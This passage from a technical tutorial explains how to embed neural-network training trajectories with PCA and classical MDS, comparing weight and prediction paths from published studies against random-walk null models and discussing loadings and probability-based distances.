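6. **Keep the raw numbers.** Save one value per item, before any averaging, centring or alignment. Store permutations and rotations as separate files, so that someone else can undo them.
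7. **Repeat the first measurement at the end.** Score the first checkpoint again after all the others. If the two results differ by more than the noise, the recording setup has changed, and the table is not ready for an embedding.

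## Embedding weights and comparing the path with a random walk

The weights hold everything a model has learned, and plotting their path through training takes only PCA and a few lines of code. But the plot is hard to interpret because a random walk, which learns nothing, produces almost the same one.

### From weight files to a path

1. **Stack.** Flatten each checkpoint into one long row, with the weights in the same order every time. Leave out other seeds unless you have matched their hidden units.
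2. **Choose an origin.** Subtract the mean of all snapshots from every row (centred PCA) or subtract the first snapshot (uncentred PCA).
3. **Multiply.** Compute the inner product of every pair of rows. Fifty checkpoints give 1,275 different products, and the software can add them up one layer at a time, so even a large model fits in memory.
4. **Decompose.** As in classical MDS, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of this table give the coordinates to plot and each component's share of the total.

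With thousands of snapshots, even the inner products take a lot of computation. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, at 1,500 successive steps. They first multiplied each snapshot by a random matrix that reduced it to 30,000 numbers. A projection of that size typically changes squared distances by about 1%.

The choice of origin matters more than it seems to. For T snapshots,

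sum of squared distances from the start = sum of squared distances from the mean + T × (distance from start to mean)².

The first uncentred component usually captures most of the last term. Suppose the weights jump 10 units in the first interval and then scatter around the new position, with each snapshot 1 unit from it in an unrelated direction. The first component of uncentred PCA then accounts for 99% of the total but describes only the jump. Centring removes the jump, so centred PCA spreads the variance over many components. Uncentred PCA is therefore better for studying how far a model has moved from its initial weights, and centred PCA for studying how it moved between checkpoints.

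### The path of a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein asked what centred PCA draws when each snapshot is the previous one plus a random step with mean zero. Two random directions in a very high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so the inner product of two different steps is close to zero. If each step has length 1, the inner product of snapshots s and t simply counts the steps they have in common, which is the smaller of s and t. For four snapshots, the table is

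(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2, 2), (1, 2, 3, 3), (1, 2, 3, 4).

Nothing random remains in this table, so every such walk gives the same picture. After centring a table of n snapshots, the eigenvalues are

λₖ = 1 / (2 − 2 cos(πk/n)), for k = 1 to n − 1,

and they add up to (n² − 1)/6. When n is large, λₖ is close to n²/(π²k²). Dividing by n²/6 gives component k a share of

6/(π²k²),

or 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three components. Twelve components account for 95% of the variance. The original derivation used n(n + 1)/2 as the total, which is the total before centring, but reached the right formula by requiring the shares to add up to 1. *PCA of High Dimensional Trajectory* (2022) supplies the correct total.

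With n = 4, the exact formula gives 68%, 20% and 12%, the same as for the constant-pace learner in the first section's worked example. That learner's steps were not random, but they were equal in length and at right angles to each other, and the PCA percentages depend only on the steps' lengths and the angles between them.

The eigenvectors are cosines, so component k follows cos(πkt/n), with an amplitude proportional to 1/k. The first component makes half a wave, moving steadily from one side to the other, while the second goes out and comes back. Since cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve. Both are Lissajous curves, which plot one cosine against another. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found excellent agreement with these predictions. The steps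 can have any distribution as long as they spread over many more directions than there are steps. With only 1,000 dimensions, the curves were noisier but kept their shape.

The random walk's steady movement along the first component is easy to mistake for directed movement. PCA is fitted to the completed walk, and its first axis lies close to the line from where the walk started to where it happened to end. *The purposeful drunkard*, an online essay, shows that this effect grows with dimension. When plotted, a 5-dimensional walk looks random, but a 500-dimensional one looks directed. The essay's author had made this mistake in earlier work on a network that did modular addition. A random sampling procedure had produced a smooth curve in the top two components, and the researchers concluded that the procedure must have some hidden bias, although every other measurement showed it to be stable.

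### Phantom oscillations in other data

The effect does not require a random walk. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA finds oscillating components in data without oscillations if the data are smooth in time or space, or consist of copies of a signal shifted in time. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) compares this with natural images, where PCA has long been known to produce wave patterns because neighbouring pixels are similar. Weights that change a little at each step are smooth in time, so a training run meets Shinn's smoothness condition almost by definition.

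In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) checked their own results against this pattern in *From Neurons to Neutrons*. They had trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and found that the internal vectors for successive proton numbers formed a helix. They gave two reasons to take the helix seriously. The components also separated even from odd numbers, which smoothness would not produce, and the network recovered most of its accuracy when they kept only the leading components and fed the result back through it.

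The second check also works for training paths. A researcher can rebuild a checkpoint from its first two or three components, load the rebuilt weights and measure the loss. If the loss is much worse than the original checkpoint's, the plotted components omit something that matters for the model's performance.

### How ResNet-50 differed from a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50 for 150,000 steps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared 1,500-step stretches from the beginning, middle and end of training with the random walk. Each component's share of the variance generally matched, except that the first component's was larger than in a random walk, especially at the end of training. The plotted curves also looked almost identical to a random walk's, but the ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards.

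A small constant drift would explain the excess. Suppose each step combines a random part of length 1 with a drift of length m in a fixed direction. Over T steps, the random parts contribute about T²/6 to the centred sum of squares and the drift contributes m²T³/12, so the ratio of the drift's contribution to the random contribution is m²T/2. With T = 1,500, a drift only 5% as long as the random part of each step accounts for about two thirds of the total variance. A first component well above 61% can therefore be good evidence of consistent movement, but that movement may be a very small part of any one step.

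A smaller model, a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, behaved differently. Its variance was concentrated in the leading components at first and spread more evenly over the rest by the middle of training. This pattern fits a random walk with a pull that shortens its distance from a minimum by a fraction α at each step. The walk starts out like an ordinary one, but after about 1/(2α) steps the pull balances the noise, and the walk wanders at a fixed distance from the minimum. In many dimensions, it almost never returns to the minimum. Over 1,000 steps, a pull of α = 0.0001 barely changed the Lissajous curves, while α = 0.1 made them unrecognisable.

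In a real network, the pull is stronger in directions where the loss is more sharply curved. Movement in those directions soon stops growing, while the weights keep drifting in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The flat directions eventually dominate the PCA, even if there are relatively few of them. A plot of the weights can therefore show mostly the changes that affect the model's predictions least.

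### A null model with the run's own step lengths

Training steps are rarely equal in length, because most schedules raise the learning rate at first and lower it later. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that whole training runs look more like a random walk with shrinking steps than one with equal steps. They fitted the rate at which the steps of a linear regression model shrank, simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate, and got very similar curves.

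The null model for a particular run needs no simulation. Let ℓᵢ be the distance between snapshots i − 1 and i. If steps of these lengths were all at right angles, the inner product of snapshots s and t, both measured from the start, would be

ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² + … + ℓₘ², where m is the smaller of s and t.

This table goes through the same centring, scaling and decomposition as the real one, so any difference between the two results comes from the directions of the steps.

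Step lengths alone can have a large effect. If they shrink steadily to zero over the run, a calculation for many snapshots gives centred shares of 65%, 14% and 6%, close to those for equal steps. But the first uncentred share rises from 81% to 89%, and the bend in the second component moves from halfway through the run to 31% of the way through. The learning-rate schedule would be enough to produce this early bend, which a researcher might otherwise attribute to an event during training.

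Shuffling the data gives a much weaker test. A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* suggested breaking up the data's correlations by resampling and comparing the eigenvalues. Reordering whole snapshots leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Shuffling each column separately destroys the link between one snapshot and the next, so even a plain random walk would appear to have significant structure.

Another commenter warned against dismissing every Lissajous curve. If a model develops in stages, the bend in the second component may mark the midpoint of its development, even when that is far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had seen this in a few systems but had only partly proved it. So a bend is worth investigating if it falls in a different place from the bend in the run's own null model.

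### A dominant direction in transformer training

*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) reports that a single direction, called the backbone, dominates the movement of a transformer's weights. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on short children's stories for 10,000 steps, using two seeds and saving a checkpoint every 200 steps. In a tenth of the training sequences, the model had to recall a value paired with a codeword, and Xu doubled the weight of this recall task at step 4,000. Xu left out the word embeddings and normalisation layers and applied uncentred PCA to the remaining 25 million weights.

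The optimiser was AdamW, which averages recent gradients and divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

A plain random walk provides a baseline for the shares Xu reports. Without centring, the inner products of a walk are again the smaller of s and t, but the share of component k is 8/((2k − 1)²π²). Xu also scaled each row to length 1 before some of the analyses. The inner products then become √(s/t) for s smaller than t, and the share of component k is 4/jₖ², where jₖ is the kth positive zero of the Bessel function J₀ (j₁ ≈ 2.405, j₂ ≈ 5.520).

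| Treatment of the table | Random walk, components 1, 2 and 3 | Xu, components 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred | 61%, 15%, 7% | – |
| Uncentred | 81%, 9%, 3% | 79%, – |
| Uncentred, rows scaled to length 1 | 69%, 13%, 5% | 71–72%, 12% |

With exactly 50 snapshots, the first share in the bottom row is 70%. The concentration Xu describes is therefore close to what a walk with no preferred direction would show. The close agreement between the two seeds adds little evidence, because every random walk in so many dimensions gives the same shares.

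Xu's second argument concerns how individual updates line up with the backbone. The cosine between a 200-step update and the backbone was 0.15 to 0.32 in the first 1,900 steps. In a walk of T equal steps, the cosine between step i and the first uncentred component is

√(2/T) cos(πi/(2T)).

For T = 50, the cosine starts at 0.20 and falls to zero. The first component is built from the steps, so each step must align slightly with it. When the steps differ in length, the cosine is also proportional to step length. If the lengths follow Xu's learning-rate schedule, the highest cosine rises to about 0.25 and occurs near step 1,500, where the learning rate peaks. Xu's highest value came near step 1,700.

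The gradients of single batches had a cosine of about 0.01 with the backbone. Xu concludes from this that the optimiser creates the direction by accumulating small, consistent signals. But the formula gives a cosine of at most 0.014 for one step of a 10,000-step random walk, so a random walk shows nearly the same contrast between one step and 200 steps.

A plain random walk does not reproduce every feature of the path. The main directions of the periods before and after step 4,000 had a cosine of 0.32, whereas the walk would give almost exactly zero. The updates also changed sign relative to the backbone near step 5,100, which never happens in the walk. In separate PCAs of the two periods, the first component explained 60% of the variance before step 4,000 and 81% after it, while random steps of equal size would give about 70% in both. Steps that get longer over time lower this share and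 steps that get shorter raise it, so the learning-rate schedule would push both figures in the observed directions.

### Changing the optimiser

To show that AdamW causes the backbone, Xu trained the same model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale the steps for each weight. The first component's share was 100% with SGD and 62% with AdamW over the same steps. Xu interprets the straight SGD path as lacking AdamW's richer structure.

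The SGD models had hardly learned anything, though. Their validation losses ended at 8.1 without momentum and 5.1 with it, compared with 1.6 for AdamW. Weight decay alone would account for their paths. If the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, as is usual for this type of model, the 25 million weights formed a vector of length 100. Weight decay pulls that vector straight towards zero. With Xu's settings, it would have moved the weights by about 40 units between steps 600 and 2,000 without momentum and by about 55 with it. Xu reports distances of 40.2 and 54.2. Xu therefore seems to have compared a model that trained with two whose weights mostly shrank.

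Xu also varied β₂, which controls how far back AdamW averages when it estimates the size of the gradients. With scaled rows, lowering β₂ from 0.99 to 0.80 reduced the first share from 69% to 64%. At β₂ = 0 the share was 53%, but the weights had moved more than a thousand times as far and the model failed the recall task completely. AdamW still rescales each step at β₂ = 0, but it divides by the size of the latest gradient alone, which can be almost zero. Without row scaling, the share fell only from 83% at β₂ = 0.99 to 81% at 0. The updates' average cosine with the backbone at β₂ = 0 is 0.10 in one of Xu's tables and 0.24 in another. The change in the share between β₂ = 0.99 and 0.80 is better evidence than the β₂ = 0 result that the optimiser affects the path, although the effect is small.

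### Adding weight decay to the null model

Weight decay was strong enough in the AdamW runs that their null model should include it too. In this fuller model, the random steps are at right angles to each other, with lengths proportional to the learning rate, and weight decay shrinks the initial weights and all earlier steps. The only unknown is the overall size of the random steps, which can be set using Xu's distance of 113.7 units between steps 600 and 2,000. The model then predicts distances of 24.6 units between steps 1 and 600 and 51 units between steps 200 and 1,000. Xu measured 24.9 and 50.7.

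A rough calculation for the 10,000-step run, using ten evenly spaced snapshots, gives the first uncentred component about 73% of the total. Keeping the learning-rate schedule but leaving out weight decay would give about 89%. Xu's 79% lies between the two, so its close match with a plain random walk is partly coincidence. It is six points above the estimate with weight decay, which may be due to some consistent movement or to the model's simplifications.

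In the same calculation, the weights advance along the first component until about step 5,700 and then move back, although the training objective doesn't change. Weight decay gradually removes the early movement, and the later random steps are too short to replace it. This could explain much of the sign change that Xu links to the heavier recall task. It could also produce an overlap between the early and late directions, since shrinking the weights reverses part of their earlier movement. Training a control without the change at step 4,000 would distinguish this explanation from Xu's.

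Some of Xu's results do not depend on the shares. In one seed, accuracy on the recall task had fallen to 0.16 by the end of training, and restarting with a fresh optimiser and a higher learning rate briefly raised it to 0.78. Recall accuracy also rose and fell with the distance from the backbone, with a correlation of 0.85 over the first 4,000 steps in that seed and 0.76 in the other. After step 6,000 the correlation was about −0.75. A random walk has no task accuracy, so it cannot explain these results. The correlations are harder to judge than the restart, because two quantities that both drift over time often correlate by chance.

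### One number per checkpoint

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, reduce each checkpoint to a single number. They apply one-dimensional classical MDS to the straight-line distances between checkpoints, so the number is the first coordinate of centred PCA.

They trained a network with one hidden layer and about 50,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. Each step of gradient descent used the whole training set, so batch sampling added no randomness. At a low learning rate, the number changed smoothly in one direction, and at a very high one it fluctuated irregularly. The smooth path is weak evidence, since the first component of a random walk also moves steadily from one side to the other.

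In a more demanding test, which concerned chaos, the researchers changed every initial weight by at most 10⁻⁸ and trained the network again. At some learning rates, the distance between the two runs grew exponentially. The rate of growth is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value means that tiny initial differences become large. The researchers estimated the exponent for 50 starting points, with five small changes to each, first using all the weights and then using the single number. Both estimates became positive at similar learning rates. The proportion of starting points with a positive exponent approached 100% at a learning rate of about 7.5, which was also where the network reached 90% accuracy fastest.

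The single number also indicated when two runs no longer followed similar paths. At a learning rate of 10, Jiménez-González and colleagues recorded the epoch when the gap between the runs stopped growing exponentially. Across starting points, this time had a correlation of 0.69 with the time when the two accuracy curves stopped moving together. They argue that accuracy is the less reliable measure because very different weights can give the same accuracy.

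One dimension out of 50,000 preserves the Lyapunov exponent, but a random direction might have worked as well, because the gap between two exponentially separating paths usually grows at the same rate along almost any fixed direction. The researchers also treat the spacing of the runs' final values on the axis as a guide to how the minima of the loss are arranged. This arrangement is harder to preserve, because two distant minima can have the same value on one axis. Distances between the final weights would show whether runs that end close together on the axis also end at nearby minima.

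## Embedding predictions and losses with principal component analysis

A model's weights can change a lot while its behaviour stays nearly the same. A table of the model's outputs on a fixed probe set leaves out most of this weight change. Reordering the hidden units doesn't affect the outputs either, so runs with different seeds, sizes or architectures can go in the same table without matching their units.

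### One table for one run or many

1. **Score every checkpoint on the probe set.** Each checkpoint becomes a row, with one column per recorded output.
2. **Stack the runs.** With R runs of T checkpoints and n columns, the table has RT rows. For a single run, R is 1.
3. **Centre once.** Subtract each column's mean over all the rows. Subtracting each run's own mean would erase any constant difference between runs.
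4. **Decompose.** Run PCA on the centred table. Each component has one entry, called a loading, for every column.
5. **Project and connect.** Multiply the centred rows by the loadings, then join each run's points in order of time.

Biologists used this method before machine-learning researchers did. Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen applied it to protein movements in 1993 and called it essential dynamics. It is also called trajectory PCA or, when applied to several runs at once, joint trajectory PCA.

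The columns can hold losses or predictions. A loss is compact, but it doesn't record the direction of an error. If the right answer is 1, predictions of 0 and 2 have the same squared error, so two models that err in opposite directions can have identical rows. Predictions keep the direction but can need far more space. A language model with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens produces 5,000 raw scores, or logits, for every probe item. Adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it makes sense to subtract their average before running PCA.

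Items with large changes dominate the result. A token whose loss falls by 10 contributes 400 times as much to the sum of squares as one whose loss falls by 0.5 over the same steps. Dividing each column by its standard deviation gives all items equal influence but also magnifies columns that contain only noise. *Structural Inference* (2025) standardises its columns this way for a joint PCA of measurements on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

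### The curve that ordinary learning draws

According to *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), the loss on a single token tends to fall in one localised step, and the timing of these steps varies widely between tokens. The 50 plotted curves were selected for their high signal, so they don't show how common this pattern is. The full release covers a million tokens.

Learning of this kind produces a curved path even though the learning has no stages. If the loss drops by the same amount on the same number of tokens between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, and drops only once for each token, the model is a larger version of the constant-pace learner from the first section. Its path is then a Lissajous curve, and its principal components explain the same shares of variance as those of a random walk.

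### Paths that turn as in-context learning appears

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses joint PCA to compare the training of language models, an idea it traces to Erhan and colleagues (2010). For each snapshot, the paper records the loss on one fixed token from each of 10,000 texts. Twelve small models with 200 snapshots each give a table of 2,400 rows and 10,000 columns. A separate table covers six larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters and about 15 snapshots each.

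Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In all the models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the natural-log units of loss. During the same period, the paths in the PCA plot turned and induction heads formed, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again.

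The one-layer model is a useful control. It was trained on the same data in the same order as the other small models, but its path did not turn in this way. It also formed no induction heads, which require attention heads in two different layers to work together. In the small models, the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, partway through the window of about 1 to 3 billion tokens. If the data or the learning rate alone had caused the turn, the one-layer model's path should have turned too.

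The evidence from the larger models is weaker because they have few snapshots. Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots at doubling intervals, so most of these models have only one, at 4.3 billion tokens, inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. A path drawn with straight lines between such distant points will have corners even if the model changed smoothly.

Olsson and colleagues ran two further tests that did not depend on the plot. In the first, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. The one-layer model then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The second test used all 10,000 losses. They subtracted the losses at the start of the window from those at the end to get the direction of the change, then removed attention heads one at a time. Removing an induction head moved the losses in the opposite direction, partly undoing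 the change.

### Turning points and stages

*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) looked for stages in the training of two small transformers. One, with about 3 million parameters, learned to predict text, and the other, with about 50,000, learned linear regression from examples in its input. The paper drew the stage boundaries from plateaus in the local learning coefficient rather than from PCA, which it applied to the models' outputs as a second source of evidence. The coefficient measures how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from a checkpoint.

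Hoogland and colleagues defined turns by smoothing the path and finding the circle that fits it most closely at each point. The curve has a vertex where many neighbouring circles nearly coincide, which happens where its curvature reaches a local maximum or minimum. They counted a turning point only if a vertex or cusp appeared at the same step in all three pairwise plots of the first three components.

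| Model | Stage boundaries (steps) | Turning points in the PCA (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 900; 6,500; 8,500; 17,000 | 7,000; 17,700 |
| Regression, one seed | 1,000; 40,000; 126,000; 320,000 | 2,500; 34,500; 106,100; 168,900 |

The language model's two turning points are close to boundaries. The match is looser in the regression model, where the last turning point comes at just over half the step number of the last boundary.

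The first three components explained 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance for the language model. A random walk gives nearly the same shares (61%, 15% and 7%), so they aren't evidence for the stages. The rule requiring a vertex in all three plots is more helpful, because the midpoint of a random walk would fail it. The midpoint is a vertex in the plots of components 1 and 2 and of components 2 and 3, but in the plot of components 1 and 3 it is an inflection, where the curve briefly straightens.

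The best support for the second turning point is what the model was learning at the time. Hoogland and colleagues took the centre of the fitted circle, used the loadings to convert it back into a set of outputs, and looked for the tokens with the most extreme values. At step 17,700, these were mostly second occurrences of a token pair, which induction heads predict. Separate measurements of attention showed induction heads forming between steps 8,500 and 17,000. A later version of the paper found the first four stages of the language model in all five seeds tested.

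Some changes inside a model don't show up in its outputs. In that later version, the attention heads that would eventually form the induction circuit began to work together between steps 900 and 6,500, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. A PCA of outputs can therefore show a flat path while internal changes that will later affect the outputs are already under way.

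### A known transition in modular addition

The modular-addition run from the first section, whose path turned as the model generalised, tests the method on a change researchers already understand. For this run, *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* trained a one-layer transformer for 500 epochs to add two numbers modulo 113, using 80% of the examples for training and 20% for validation. The table held the model's losses on a fixed set of validation examples.

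To explain why PCA should work here, the post describes a model that learns half of its data first and then the other half. It suggests that PCA would find two large components, one for each half. Two components would be enough, but each would involve both halves. If the halves have the same number of items and improve at the same steady pace, the first component explains 80% of the variance and has equal loadings on every item. The second explains 20%, with positive loadings on one half and negative loadings on the other. The first component therefore measures overall improvement, and the second measures the difference between the halves. Plotted on these axes, the model's path is a V with its corner where the model switches halves.

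The turn in the path means that the validation examples differed in when or how much their losses changed. If all the losses had risen and fallen in proportion, the path would have stayed on a straight line. However, the demonstration follows only one run, which generalised. It confirms that PCA can detect a large known change, as can a hidden Markov model fitted to statistics of the weights, but estimating a false-alarm rate would require runs that never generalise.

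### Two reference predictors

Carroll and colleagues studied a task for which they could write down two good solutions in advance. Each input sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and

y = t · x + noise, with noise variance σ² = 0.125.

The list t, called the task, stays the same within a sequence, and the model has to infer it from the pairs it has already seen. During training, t came from a fixed set of M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 2¹⁵ (32,768) across models. One more model received a new random task in every sequence. All 24 models started from the same weights, and each had two layers and 2.65 million parameters.

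The first reference predictor is ridge regression, which assumes that t could be any list of normally distributed numbers. If A holds the earlier inputs, one per row, and b holds their y values, its estimate is

t̂ = (AᵀA + σ²I)⁻¹ Aᵀb.

The second is the memorising predictor, which Carroll and colleagues call dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. It knows the M training tasks and averages them, giving each a weight of

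exp(−(sum of the task's squared errors so far) / 2σ²).

Suppose, in one dimension, that the training tasks are t = 1 and t = −1, and the first pair is x = 1, y = 0.5. Ridge regression estimates t as 0.5/1.125 = 0.44. The memorising predictor gives the two tasks weights of e⁻¹ and e⁻⁹, so its estimate is 0.999. If the next x is 2, ridge regression predicts 0.89 and the memorising predictor predicts 2.00. The memorising predictor is better for sequences built from the training tasks. For a new task such as t = 0.5, more pairs only shift its weights between 1 and −1, while the ridge estimate gets closer to 0.5.

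Neither predictor requires training, so researchers can run both on the probe set. Carroll and colleagues built their 512 probe sequences from the one task shared by all 24 training sets. Each predictor produces 8,192 numbers, in the same columns as a checkpoint's. Researchers can subtract the checkpoints' mean from these numbers and apply the same loadings to plot the predictor as a landmark. Carroll and colleagues fitted the PCA only to the checkpoints, about 53,000 rows. Including the predictors could have tilted the axes towards them, which would have caused part of the separation between them.

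The landmarks help to interpret a direction that is otherwise identified only by a number. Ridge regression is the same for every M, so it is a single point. The memorising predictor has a different point for each M, and these points approach ridge regression as M grows. For very large M the two predictors almost agree, so a model's closeness to one of them is little evidence of which it resembles.

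### The detour through ridge regression

In the plane of the first two components, the paths depended on the number of training tasks.

| Training tasks (M) | Path | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Straight to the memorising predictor | Memorising |
| 6 and 8 | Slightly deflected towards ridge regression | Memorising |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge regression, then to the memorising predictor | Memorising |
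| 182 and 256 | Towards ridge regression, then partly away | In between |
| 362 or more, and unlimited | Straight to ridge regression | Ridge regression |

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal had already seen signs of this detour in the loss on new tasks. For 16 to 128 training tasks, that loss falls towards the level of ridge regression and then rises again. The PCA shows that the models' predictions on a training task also change direction.

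Carroll and colleagues trust this turning point in the PCA plot only because it agrees with the loss on new tasks, which comes from different sequences and wasn't used in the PCA. The turning point also depends on M. The loss on new tasks reached its minimum at step 2,570 for 16 tasks, step 9,200 for 64 and step 14,700 for 128. All 24 models had the same checkpoint spacing and learning-rate schedule, so neither can explain why the turning point comes later with more tasks or disappears at both ends of the range of M.

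Of the 24 models, 12 ended near the memorising predictor and 10 near ridge regression. A joint PCA of two such groups is likely to have a component that separates them, and a different selection of M values would have changed that component's size. The detour is more surprising, because the selection of M values doesn't explain why models that end up memorising move towards the ridge regression group first.

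Checkpoint spacing affects how visible the detour is. For 16 to 46 tasks, the loss on new tasks reached its minimum before or shortly after step 3,000, 2% of the way through training. Only 30 of the 1,501 evenly spaced checkpoints come before that step, compared with more than half of the logarithmically spaced ones. This probably helps explain why Carroll and colleagues got different curves when they analysed the evenly spaced checkpoints alone.

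Three smaller architectures gave similar results. All models of the main architecture started from the same initial weights, which makes them easier to compare, but the spread between seeds remains unknown.

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Ridge regression is simpler but slightly less accurate on the training tasks, and training may favour simple solutions at first and accurate ones later. They estimated complexity with the local learning coefficient. For models that ended up memorising, this estimate rose with the number of tasks M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the M where the detour begins. By this explanation, every model should eventually leave ridge regression, but the models trained on 362 or more tasks stayed there until training ended, which Carroll and colleagues leave as an open question.

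### What 27.5% of the variance permits

The first two components explain only 27.5% of the variance in this study, but this is not a sign of failure. If 24 random walks started from the same point and then took unrelated steps, the first two joint components would explain only about 7%, because each walk would need its own directions. The 24 models therefore share much more of their movement than unrelated walks would, which is unsurprising because they all learn versions of the same task. The 76% expected for a single random walk is not comparable with the figure for a table of many runs.

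A small component can also reflect a real change that affects few items. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the points are tokens instead of checkpoints, and each token's coordinates describe how strongly the model's attention heads respond to it. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, and repeated token pairs spread out along that component relative to other tokens.

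Low explained variance mainly limits what distances in the plot can mean. Because the components are at right angles,

(full distance)² = (distance in the plot)² + (distance in the omitted components)².

The distance between two snapshots in the plot can never exceed the full distance between them, so snapshots that look far apart are far apart, but snapshots that look close may be far apart too. Averaged over all pairs of snapshots, the squared distance in Carroll and colleagues' plot is 27.5% of the full squared distance. The plot can therefore show that a model moved away from ridge regression, but not that it ever came close to it.

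### Checking nearness in the full space

A landmark's position in the plot can be misleading. In the first section's worked example, a model learned three inputs in order, and each loss fell from 3 to 1. Suppose a reference model has learned the first and third inputs but not the second, so its losses are (1, 3, 1). Subtracting the old means and applying the old loadings puts it at (−0.29, 0.71). In the plot, it looks about equally close to checkpoint 3 (1.47) and checkpoint 4 (1.41), but the full distances are 2.83 and 2.00. The plot omits the third component, where the reference model's coordinate is −1.71, larger in magnitude than either plotted coordinate.

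The same thing happens in large language models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applies a single PCA to the training paths of Pythia models of all sizes. The paths overlap in the leading components, which suggests that models of different sizes pass through the same states. But fully trained models of different sizes differ more in their predicted probabilities than successive checkpoints of one model do. These differences are in lower components, which a plot of the leading ones omits.

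Carroll and colleagues made this check by measuring each model's distance to their landmarks, the memorising predictor and ridge regression, without projecting onto the components. They measured these distances at the end of training and at the step where the model's loss on new tasks was lowest. The results show which final models approximate the memorising predictor and which models come close to ridge regression during training.

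A plot with landmarks should include each landmark's distance from the plotted plane and its full distance from the nearest checkpoint. The second distance needs a scale, such as the distance between the two landmarks. For example, a model that comes within 1 unit of ridge regression clearly resembles it if the two landmarks are 10 units apart, but may be equally close to both if they are only 1 unit apart.

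### Reading the loadings

The loadings show which probe items a component depends on. Each component had 8,192 loadings, too many to read one by one, so Carroll and colleagues grouped them by position in the sequence and averaged their absolute values. The second component relied most on positions 3 to 5, the third on positions 1 and 2, and the fourth on later positions. The two reference predictors differ most at early positions, where the model has seen few pairs and has to rely on its assumptions about t, and they nearly agree after many pairs. This pattern supports reading the second component as the choice between ridge regression and memorising.

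Averages of absolute values show where a component acts but not in which direction. A stricter test is to subtract one reference predictor's 8,192 numbers from the other's and compute the cosine between this difference and the component's loadings. Two unrelated directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be far beyond chance, but the component would capture only 9% of the squared difference between the predictors, which is too little to call it the axis of memorisation.

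A component's sign is arbitrary, but the relative signs of two loadings matter. In a table of losses, items with the same sign get better or worse together as a model moves along the component, while items with opposite signs trade off. In an example Olsson and colleagues take from the opening of a Harry Potter novel, their model got better at completing the repeated name "Dursley" as in-context learning appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. A component capturing this change would have loadings of opposite sign on the two tokens.

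When two components explain similar shares of the variance, they can rotate within their plane, which makes their individual loadings unreliable. Fitting PCA separately on two random halves of the checkpoints shows whether this is happening. If the loadings change but the plane stays the same, only claims about the plane as a whole are safe. The direction between two landmarks in that plane is then a better axis to interpret than either component, because it doesn't depend on how PCA divided the variance.

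## Embedding from distances between predicted probabilities

Ordinary PCA measures the straight-line distance between two predictions, so a change of 0.1 in a probability counts the same whatever the starting value. On a question with two options, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) covers the same distance, 0.14, as moving from (0.89, 0.11) to (0.99, 0.01). Yet the first move barely changes what a model predicts, while the other makes the second option eleven times less likely.

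A more meaningful distance would depend on how easily an observer could tell two models apart from samples of their answers. Classical MDS accepts any table of distances, so a researcher can use these distances and still plot a path.

### Overlap and the Bhattacharyya distance

Such distances start from the overlap between two sets of probabilities p and q for the same input, which is the sum of √(p(c) q(c)) over the possible answers c. The overlap is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if no answer has a nonzero probability in both. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the overlap is √0.45 + √0.05 = 0.894.

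If a model answers N probe inputs independently, the overlap between two snapshots is the product of the N separate overlaps. The Hellinger distance, here 2(1 − overlap), therefore quickly approaches its maximum of 2 as N grows. If every input has an overlap of 0.894, the distance is 0.21 for one input, 1.34 for ten and 1.99 for fifty. With 50,000 inputs, even an overlap of 0.999 on each gives a product of about 10⁻²². All pairs of different snapshots are then almost equally far apart, so a plot can't show which ones are more similar. For 100 equidistant snapshots, all 99 nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so two dimensions explain only 2% of the variance.

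The Bhattacharyya distance avoids the ceiling by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

d = −(1/N) × the sum over inputs of log(overlap on that input).

For the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) on one input, d = −log 0.894 = 0.11, and d is still 0.11 if 50,000 inputs all have this pair of predictions. Under this distance, the two moves in the opening example have different sizes, 0.005 and 0.029.

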